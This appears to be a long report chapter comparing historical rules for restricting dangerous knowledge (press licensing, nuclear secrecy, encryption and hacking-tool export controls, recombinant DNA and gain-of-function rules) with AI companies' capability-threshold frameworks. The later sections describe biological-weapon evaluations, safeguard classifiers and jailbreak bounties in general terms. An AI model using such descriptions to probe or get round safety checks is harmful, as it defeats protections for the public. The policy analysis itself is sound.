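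He also imagined a reader who picks up an approved book and asks about the licenser, "who shall warrant me his judgment?" The bookseller answers that the state does. The reader replies that the state may misjudge a licenser as easily as the licenser may misjudge an author. Appointing someone to check the licensers would not resolve his objection, because he could ask the same question about the checker.

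Milton had visited Galileo in Italy and cited Galileo's treatment as an example of how licensing harmed learning. But Milton accepted some control. He would have let the authorities burn a harmful book after publication, he excluded Catholicism from his plea for toleration, and a few years later he licensed a government newspaper himself.

The pamphlet had no visible effect on the law. After the monarchy returned, Parliament passed a new licensing act in 1662. It again divided licensing by subject, giving law books to senior judges, history and politics to the secretaries of state, and most other books to the bishops. The act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. Parliament let it lapse from 1679 to 1685, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it.

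The Commons gave mostly practical reasons. Members complained about the Stationers' monopoly and about officials searching people's houses. They also pointed out that the act punished a customs officer for opening a box of foreign books without a licenser present, although he could not know the box held books until he opened it.

After 1695 people could print what they liked, and the authorities prosecuted them afterwards if they had broken the law. This became the usual understanding of a free press in England and later in America. American judges call an order that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, and they regard it as the most serious limit on speech. That doctrine later conflicted with efforts to keep the hydrogen bomb secret.

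### Secret from birth

The officials who began nuclear secrecy understood their material very well. In April 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write a history of it for the public. Smyth agreed on release rules with the project's director, Leslie Groves, and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman. The report could include information that readers needed to understand the project, that was already generally known or could be deduced, or that had no significance for making bombs. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

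The rule about deduction is the hardest of these to apply, because an official has to guess what a capable stranger could work out alone. Groves's scientists could judge this because they had recently worked it out themselves. A committee under Tolman listed the project's activities and gave each a classification, and four reviewers then released about 500 documents by the end of the year.

Congress then adopted a much broader rule. In February 1946, while Congress was debating an atomic energy bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Members toughened the bill's section called "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Congress's 1954 definition of the category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as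 plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

Information can be Restricted Data even if nobody has stamped it as such. In the government's interpretation, a physicist's new idea about bomb design is secret as soon as the physicist thinks of it, even at home. People therefore call such information "born secret".

This suited officials who did not yet know which facts would matter, but it made scientists' work difficult. The government declassified little at first, and critics wrote of an "intolerable fear" that publishing any finding would break the law. They asked the Atomic Energy Commission to publish catalogues of what was *not* restricted. In 1950 the commission persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 printed copies of an issue containing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Publication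 rules would not have stopped the spies inside the wartime project who had helped the Soviet Union build the atomic bomb it tested in 1949.

Officials later chose a milder rule for some topics. Researchers could work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, the step that produces bomb-grade uranium, until a method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. One expert on classification described such information as secret from adolescence instead of birth.

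The broader doctrine reached a court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, had commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Working from public sources, he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even though his sources were public. It offered to help rewrite the article without that data, and when the magazine refused, it asked Judge Robert Warren to stop publication.

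Morland and the editors could not answer the government properly because they could not attend the closed hearings. They had refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what happened. Warren could not settle the physics himself, so he compared the possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing a magazine would harm free speech, but letting it publish by mistake might help a country build a hydrogen bomb, and nobody could undo that. In March he issued a temporary injunction.

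The secret soon got out. Officials had declassified weapons reports by mistake, and a researcher found them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

Few readers could have judged whether Morland's article was right, but by going to court, the government showed that it took his account seriously. Censors of printed books had a similar problem. As McMahon observes, crossing out a passage also highlights it.

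No court has made a final ruling on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional, and it remains law. Its supporters can point out that few countries have built hydrogen bombs, but it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to this, because a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard far more easily than an idea. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb from public sources. The government classified his paper, but he would still have needed plutonium to build the bomb.

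### Counting bits and describing hacking tools

The United States had much more trouble controlling encryption programs, which require no rare materials to write. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, warned that publishing research on encryption could violate arms-export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking Congress for legislation but settled for asking researchers to submit their papers for review voluntarily. The arrangement broke down after about ten years as commercial cryptography grew.

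Export law, which officials also applied to AI models in June 2026, gave the government more power. Companies may generally export a product unless it is on a control list. Encryption software was on the US munitions list. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for many mass-market encryption programs, but only if the programs used secret keys no longer than 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second would test them all in 13 days, and a thousand such computers would take 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same thousand computers would need far longer than the age of the universe. The 40-bit limit therefore let foreigners buy encryption that would stop a casual eavesdropper but not the NSA.

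The limit on key length was easy for officials to apply, since anybody can count bits. The NSA also understood encryption better than almost anyone, but it could not control how fast computers improved or what other people did. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare machines to break a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in about eight days. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption to the customers whom American companies had to refuse. Officials also made some strange distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let people export a textbook containing printed encryption programs but refused permission to export a disk with the same programs on it.

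Officials also drew an odd line between encryption, which they controlled, and hash functions, which reduce a text to a short fingerprint and were generally unrestricted. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system, so a small addition to an uncontrolled tool produced a controlled one. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because it gave officials so much discretion. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did.

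From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review. People could also publish source code online if they notified the government. Many web servers continued to accept weak keys after the rule requiring them ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

The next rule, on hacking tools, was harder to write because there was nothing to count. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. By 2013 European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and members wanted to restrict the trade. They defined "intrusion software", in brief, as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts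 or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled exports of the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software, and of the technology for developing it.

This describes spyware, but it also describes the exploit that a security researcher writes to show that a flaw is serious, and "technology" could include an explanation of how the exploit works. A researcher who reported a flaw to a foreign software company might therefore need an export licence to help that company fix it. The drafters had exempted some tools by name, such as debuggers, to protect legitimate work, but they had missed much of what defenders ordinarily share with each other.

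In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software, but dropped the draft after strong objections from security companies and researchers. HP withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk of moving exploits across borders. In December 2017 the Arrangement's members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to an attack. The exemption depended on who was sending the information, to whom and why, and the members left the description of the software largely unchanged. Defenders and attackers often write the same code, so a better description of it would probably not have solved the problem.

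### Forbidden until cleared, or permitted until listed

English licensing and the Restricted Data rules both forbade everything in their fields until an official cleared it. Export controls mostly leave things free until an official lists them, as the Index did for books already in circulation.

People with a poor understanding of a field are unlikely to write a good list. They will leave out dangers they have not thought of, and they may describe the others badly, as happened with intrusion software. This seems to favour forbidding everything until someone has cleared it. Suppose that officials have a pile of papers and cannot tell which are dangerous. Let *p* be the share that are dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing one of those, and *D* the loss from holding back a harmless one. Holding all of them is better than releasing all of them when

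*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

If one paper in a thousand is dangerous, withholding all of them is justified only if the harm from that paper would be more than 999 times the loss from withholding a harmless one. That is plausible for hydrogen bomb designs but very implausible for almanacs.

But officials who cannot pick out the dangerous papers may not know *p* or *H* either. Warren was in roughly this position, and he decided based on the worst case. People can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any research, so officials who always decide this way will forbid a great deal of it.

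Clearing a work can also take more understanding than listing it as dangerous, because an official can list it after recognising one harmful use but has to be fairly confident that it has none before clearing it. If nobody competent is willing to clear it, as at Padua, a temporary hold can last indefinitely. Officials also have little reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for a harmful release but will not hear about a discovery that a restriction prevented. Milton wrote in *Areopagitica* of the "incredible loss" from hindering the search for new truth, and nobody has found a good way to measure that loss.

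The case for caution is strongest when a release cannot be undone. Officials can publish a withheld paper later, but, as Sarpi understood, they cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. Developers can likewise delay releasing a model's weights, but they cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

Banning knowledge until a reviewer clears it also depends on controlling the copies. In 1946 the American government controlled most of the country's nuclear laboratories and material. The Church could enforce its bans in Italian libraries but had little success in France. The NSA understood encryption thoroughly but could not stop foreign companies from selling it. Poor understanding of a subject is therefore a good reason to ban it first only when the possible harm is extreme and hard to reverse, and when the few people who hold the knowledge will obey. Even then, somebody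 has to pay for reviewers who can clear harmless work quickly.

The "adolescence" rule for isotope separation is a compromise that leaves research open until the work shows a particular sign of danger. It avoids restricting most harmless work, but it works only if people can recognise that sign in time and researchers report it.

Whichever default they choose, officials who know they understand a subject poorly should expect to make some mistakes, so they need an easy way to drop a rule. The English licensing act lapsed because Parliament had to vote to renew it and eventually did not. The decree of 1616 had no expiry date and was overturned only two centuries later, after a stubborn professor appealed to the pope.

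## How did biologists restrict research whose risks were uncertain?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into the cells of another, a technique they call recombinant DNA. Talbot describes a typical experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A researcher takes plasmids, which are small loops of DNA, out of bacteria and cuts them open with an enzyme. She mixes them with cut DNA from a frog or a person, and some of the loops close again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. She then puts these loops into bacteria, and each bacterium copies its loop every time it divides.

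The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a strain carrying part of a tumour virus could spread and make people ill. The biologists had to write rules for organisms that nobody had made yet.

### A pause and a meeting

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria genes for toxins and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

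Biologists could not learn whether the danger was real just by pausing their research. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, quoted in *Trust in Science*, described the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". Measuring the risk required experiments that biologists were avoiding because they might be dangerous.

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could proceed. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported the group's conclusion that most of the work could resume behind barriers matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted protection to start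 high and change as people learned more.

Some barriers were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others were biological, such as bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which researchers could use to make an escape less serious. With these barriers, biologists did not have to choose between forbidding all research until someone cleared it and permitting all of it until someone found a danger.

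### Matching containment to a guess

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this idea into detailed rules in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added special procedures and safety cabinets, and P3 kept the room at lower pressure so that air flowed in. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

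There were also three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. An EK1 system combined the common laboratory strain K-12 with an approved plasmid or virus to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the system and show in laboratory tests that at most about one cell in a hundred million could maintain the foreign DNA outside special conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

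Every permitted experiment needed a level of each kind. Here are some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers chopped up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the mixture of fragments:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 | EK2 |
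| Embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Bacteria of the lowest hazard class that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Primate DNA faced the strictest restrictions because its genes might work in people and because primate tissue can harbour viruses that infect people. DNA from embryos faced looser restrictions than DNA from adults because embryonic tissue was less likely to contain viruses. DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* faced the loosest restrictions because those combinations had presumably occurred in nature.

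These containment levels were not based on measured risk. If researchers purified a fragment to 99 percent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, they could drop one step in either physical (P) or biological (EK) containment. Bird DNA then needed P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1. The rule gave researchers a practical reason to find out what a fragment contained, since doing so could let them work more freely.

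Singer also lists six kinds of experiment that NIH deferred. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or make bacteria carry genes for powerful toxins, such as the one that causes botulism. They could not make plant diseases worse, spread drug resistance that would make a treatment less effective, or release any recombinant organism into the environment. They also could not grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, although the committee could grant exceptions. British officials wrote similar rules at the same time but did not prohibit any experiment outright.

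The American rules were tighter in practice than they appear in the table. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems and no EK3 systems, so anyone who wanted to do a shotgun experiment with primate DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories. NIH's rules were also stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to its notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The rules applied only to researchers NIH funded until other federal agencies adopted them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977, some of which would have covered private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

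### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider what was known about *E. coli* K-12. According to Talbot, they agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. In December 1978 NIH published a major revision of its guidelines, which lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

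Biologists also tested the danger directly. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. The experiment tested only one virus in one animal, but the researchers had chosen a case where infection would be easy to see.

The 1978 revision also let anyone propose further changes. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of its advisory committee, the committee voted, and an official published a decision. Under this procedure, NIH amended the rules about every three months. When companies wanted to make human insulin in more than ten litres of culture, they applied voluntarily and NIH approved their applications.

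In 1983, Talbot reported that over ten years of experiments with millions of recombinant organisms had produced no demonstrated hazard. He worked for NIH, so he was not a neutral judge, and a good safety record behind strong barriers is weak evidence about what would happen without them. But the record stayed good as researchers relaxed the barriers in stages, which makes it fairly likely that the early estimates of risk were too high.

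### What Asilomar left out

Critics say the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. Berg and colleagues discussed accidents in detail but did not mention that someone might use the technique to make a weapon. The people who stood to gain from the research also decided how safe it had to be, although an escaped bacterium could have infected people outside the field.

The scientists' defenders can argue that states were dealing with weapons separately, by treaty. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the meeting. This defence is only partly convincing, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty and still ran a large secret weapons programme. Containment also does little against misuse, because a person who means to spread a germ will not keep it contained.

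The reply about the public is better, though most of it concerns events after the Asilomar conference. Journalists attended the conference and reported on it. In 1976 NIH's committee of 14 scientists asked for lay members and got a professor of government and a bioethicist. After 1978 at least six of the committee's 25 voting members had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Every local safety committee also had to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

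Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1976, when its council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a review board. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with a few additions. So lay people could learn enough to reach a reasonable decision, but they needed a great deal of time to judge a single technique.

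### The bird flu papers

Misuse became the main question in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, mostly from poultry, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's group altered H5N1, while Kawaoka's put an altered H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. Both groups submitted papers to leading journals.

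The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. In late 2011 the board unanimously advised that the journals publish the general findings but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought the possible harm was too great to risk. They wanted health officials and flu researchers with a good reason to receive the full details, but nobody found a workable way to arrange that.

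In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu specialists, who preferred full publication after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

The majority voted for publication partly because they thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm. They had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains in birds, and they worried that secrecy would discourage countries from sharing samples. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that the government had arranged the meeting's briefings to favour publication.

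The board changed its position partly because it learned that it had misunderstood how deadly Fouchier's virus was. But much of the disagreement was about whether someone would misuse the methods and how much they would help flu surveillance, and animal experiments could not answer either question. The researchers had also already made the viruses and written up the work by the time the board had to decide, so it could only restrict what they published.

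In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause that was planned to last 60 days but lasted about a year. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. His paper and Kawaoka's had both appeared by the end of June 2012.

### Lists of germs and reviews of cases

After the bird flu dispute, American officials tried to identify such research before anyone funded it. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review research that involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and could have one of seven named kinds of effect, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A second policy in 2014 gave universities similar duties.

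An administrator can apply a list like this quickly. H5N1 was on it, but ordinary seasonal flu and the virus that causes SARS were not. The virus that causes MERS, an often fatal disease related to SARS, was also missing because doctors did not identify it until later that year. A laboratory could therefore make a coronavirus spread more easily between mammals without triggering the policy.

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments, known as gain-of-function research, that were expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause also covered work that few people had worried about, and NIH soon let some of it resume, including attempts to develop animals in which to study MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing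 individual projects. Reviewers asked whether researchers could reasonably expect an experiment to create or use any enhanced pathogen able to cause a pandemic, not just flu, SARS or MERS viruses.

Case-by-case review can cover a germ that nobody thought to list, but it is slow. Fouchier and Kawaoka waited about four years for permission to resume some of their flu work. The public learned of the approvals from a news report in 2019.

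The framework was also applied inconsistently, because the funding agencies decided which projects to send to the review panel. The panel considered only three projects in its first five years. NIH judged that bat coronavirus experiments it supported in Wuhan did not qualify for review, and some scientists still think they should have. In 2023 Congress's auditors found that the framework did not give the agencies a clear standard for what researchers could "reasonably anticipate".

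The government issued a broader policy in May 2024, with a longer list of agents and a separate category for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It drops the list of agents and keeps nearly the same seven effects as in 2012. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these effects, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. They may fund work that only has the potential to achieve such an effect after an independent body has reviewed it, normally within 90 days. Work has this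 potential if relevant experts would expect the effect with a "non-trivial likelihood".

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomes the change. He argues that lists could never cover everything biologists might do, and he says the policy rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Universities now have to distinguish a substantial risk from a non-trivial likelihood, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that no list of pathogens will settle this. Suppose a laboratory grows flu virus alongside antibodies to learn which mutations escape a vaccine. One committee might call this forbidden and another might send it for review. If the virus changes unexpectedly and the work may now be forbidden, the researcher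 must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise the change can lose federal funds for up to five years, which is a strong incentive to avoid the whole area. Experts cited in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Companies that make DNA to order face the same change. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard required them to detect sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if those sequences resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the standard took effect, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that officials had not issued the guidance they had promised. Comparing an order with a list is routine for a computer, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is often a research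 problem.

The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have published their instructions and set up the review system. The policy allowed 90 days for the review body and up to 180 days, until January 2027, for the rest. Its main prohibitions apply only to federally funded work. Jones Day (2026) noted in November that stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns.

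### Why one set of rules was easier to correct

The recombinant DNA rules changed quickly partly because nobody had presented them as final. Berg and colleagues called their risk levels "interim assignments", and the 1976 guidelines required a review at least once a year. Unlike opponents of the decree of 1616, a scientist could therefore ask for a lower level without accusing anyone of a mistake.

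It also helped that anyone could request a change and get a decision in public. The 2014 funding pause was also provisional, but outsiders had no regular way to amend it, and its end depended on officials finishing a new policy. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, which is much better than no required review but slow compared with the quarterly amendments of the early 1980s.

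The biggest difference was that biologists could find out whether K-12 survives in the gut or passes on a virus, and most of them accepted the answers. Before ending the 2014 pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. But the study had to rely on guesses about rare accidents and the intentions of unknown people, and scientists still disagree about the result. Promising to revise a restriction when the evidence comes in doesn't help much unless people can say what evidence would justify a change.

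Even a rule that people can correct has to be updated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified germs and toxins. The old guidelines depended heavily on whether someone had altered an organism's genes, although an unaltered virus can be far more dangerous than an altered laboratory bacterium.

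### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers have borrowed the idea of safeguards that get stricter as the danger increases. The 1976 rules worked under conditions that mostly don't hold for general AI models.

The biologists chose what to put into a bacterium, so they could classify an experiment by its estimated risk before doing it. Developers learned of Mythos Preview's hacking skill only after the model was finished. They could still follow the rule for shotgun experiments by restricting a model most heavily while they know least about what it contains. But they have no equivalent of purifying a DNA fragment to 99 percent and showing that it carries nothing harmful.

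Containment also interfered less with biologists' work than it does with an AI company's business. Researchers use bacteria inside the laboratory, so a strain that dies outside it is just as useful to them. But an AI company earns money from a general model by letting large numbers of outsiders use it. If the company publishes the parameters, it can't make the copies work only in approved places.

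Evidence also stays valid longer in biology. K-12 remained much the same strain from year to year, so a finding in 1977 could justify a looser rule in 1978. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a developer who relaxed a restriction because last year's model was harmless would be relying on tests of a different system.

NIH could enforce its rules because most academic biologists needed federal grants. The largest AI companies pay for their own research, so a government can't restrict them by attaching conditions to grants.

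## How are AI capabilities sorted into levels of danger?

The largest AI companies have written most of the rules that sort their models by danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with such rules, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The leading companies build theirs around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

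### From a route to harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer identifies a way a model could lead to severe harm, specifies the capability that would make this possible, chooses what evidence would show that a model has that capability, and decides which safeguards it must then apply.

Developers don't set danger levels for every conceivable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in an area only if the company can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the ability involved. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a measurable ability is sensible, because a threshold that nobody can test will never trigger anything, but it can keep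 a danger off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it.

Anthropic went through all four steps for CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The route to harm starts with a person who wants to make and release a known pathogen but lacks the skill. The work can easily go wrong at many points, and a model that helped at enough of them would make the attack possible. Anthropic therefore defines the ability as significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

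Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking students to build and release a weapon. Anthropic instead uses substitute tasks and decides beforehand what score would be notable. On two long exercises on planning how to acquire a pathogen, the notable score was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored far below the notable level on another test, designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks. Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that the model "may cross" the threshold.

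Anthropic then applied the CB-1 safeguards. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and only approved users can get an exemption. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and protects the model's parameters against theft.

The link between the ability and the evidence is the weakest, because the score of 0.80 is not part of the definition. Claude Mythos 5, the previous model, scored only 0.77 on one of the two exercises. Anthropic treated it as CB-1 anyway, explaining that its answers were short and left out small steps that the marking scheme rewards. That explanation is probably right, but it means the company's staff decide the level by judgement and use the scores as one input.

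### Different lines for the same danger

The table compares how four frameworks describe the danger of weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's levels come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, come from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

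| Framework | Known chemical or biological weapons | New chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | *Critical*: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | *High*: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
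| Anthropic | *CB-1*: significantly helps people with basic training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | *CB-2*: replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | One level for both, and for nuclear and radiological weapons: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the severe harm one would expect | Same level | One level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the severe harm one would expect |
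| EU code | Developers define their own levels | Developers define their own levels | Developers define their own levels |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 look similar but differ in what the weapon-maker has to achieve. A model reaches High if it helps a novice create a weapon. To reach CB-1, it must also help people use the weapon, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. Under a literal reading, a model that helped a chemistry student make a small amount of a known nerve agent would reach High but might not reach CB-1. Google DeepMind's wording instead requires an estimate of expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to cause it as well as on what the model can do.

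OpenAI compares each model with the tools of 2021. If it compared each model with the one before it instead, many small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

For new weapons, OpenAI looks at whether a model enables an expert, while Anthropic looks at whether it can replace one. Anthropic's footnotes to its level, CB-2, describe a team that has millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates. The team needs specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, and its weapon could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model that makes such a team much faster without replacing anyone stays below CB-2. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was roughly like this, since it would probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. It would be harder to decide whether the same model meets OpenAI's definition.

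The consequences of reaching these levels differ more than their definitions do. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic must extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

Both companies also have levels for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's threshold would be reached sooner. One of its tests is whether the pace of progress has doubled, so that developers achieve two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which gives a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a gain of about 81 in one year would count as double the rate. OpenAI's corresponding test for its Critical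 level is a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. Each company also has an alternative test, based on whether AI can do the researchers' work.

Some dangers have no threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks, although cyber capabilities were the company's reason for withholding Mythos Preview and are among its reasons for filtering Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons programmes run by states with moderate resources, but its 2026 table covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for further research and says any response would have to account for the difficulty of handling classified information. Under the American rules on Restricted Data, a company that wrote a good test of nuclear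 bomb design might be creating classified information.

Frameworks differ widely on persuasion. The EU code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Google DeepMind has a level for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company deals with persuasion outside the framework, for instance by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't cover persuasion either. The company compared Mythos 5.1 with a separate threshold for harmful manipulation but called the result inconclusive, because recent models score near the top of the test and the people they try to influence in it are simulated.

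Because the thresholds are set at severe harm, they also exclude most of the best-documented misuse, such as fraud. Companies have other rules against fraud, but a model could help with a very large number of small crimes without coming near any of these thresholds.

### Rating a model when nobody is sure

Developers often can't tell whether a model has reached a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

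OpenAI did the same with cyberattacks. In one common test, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on such a test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was therefore planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI later treated models as High as a precaution.

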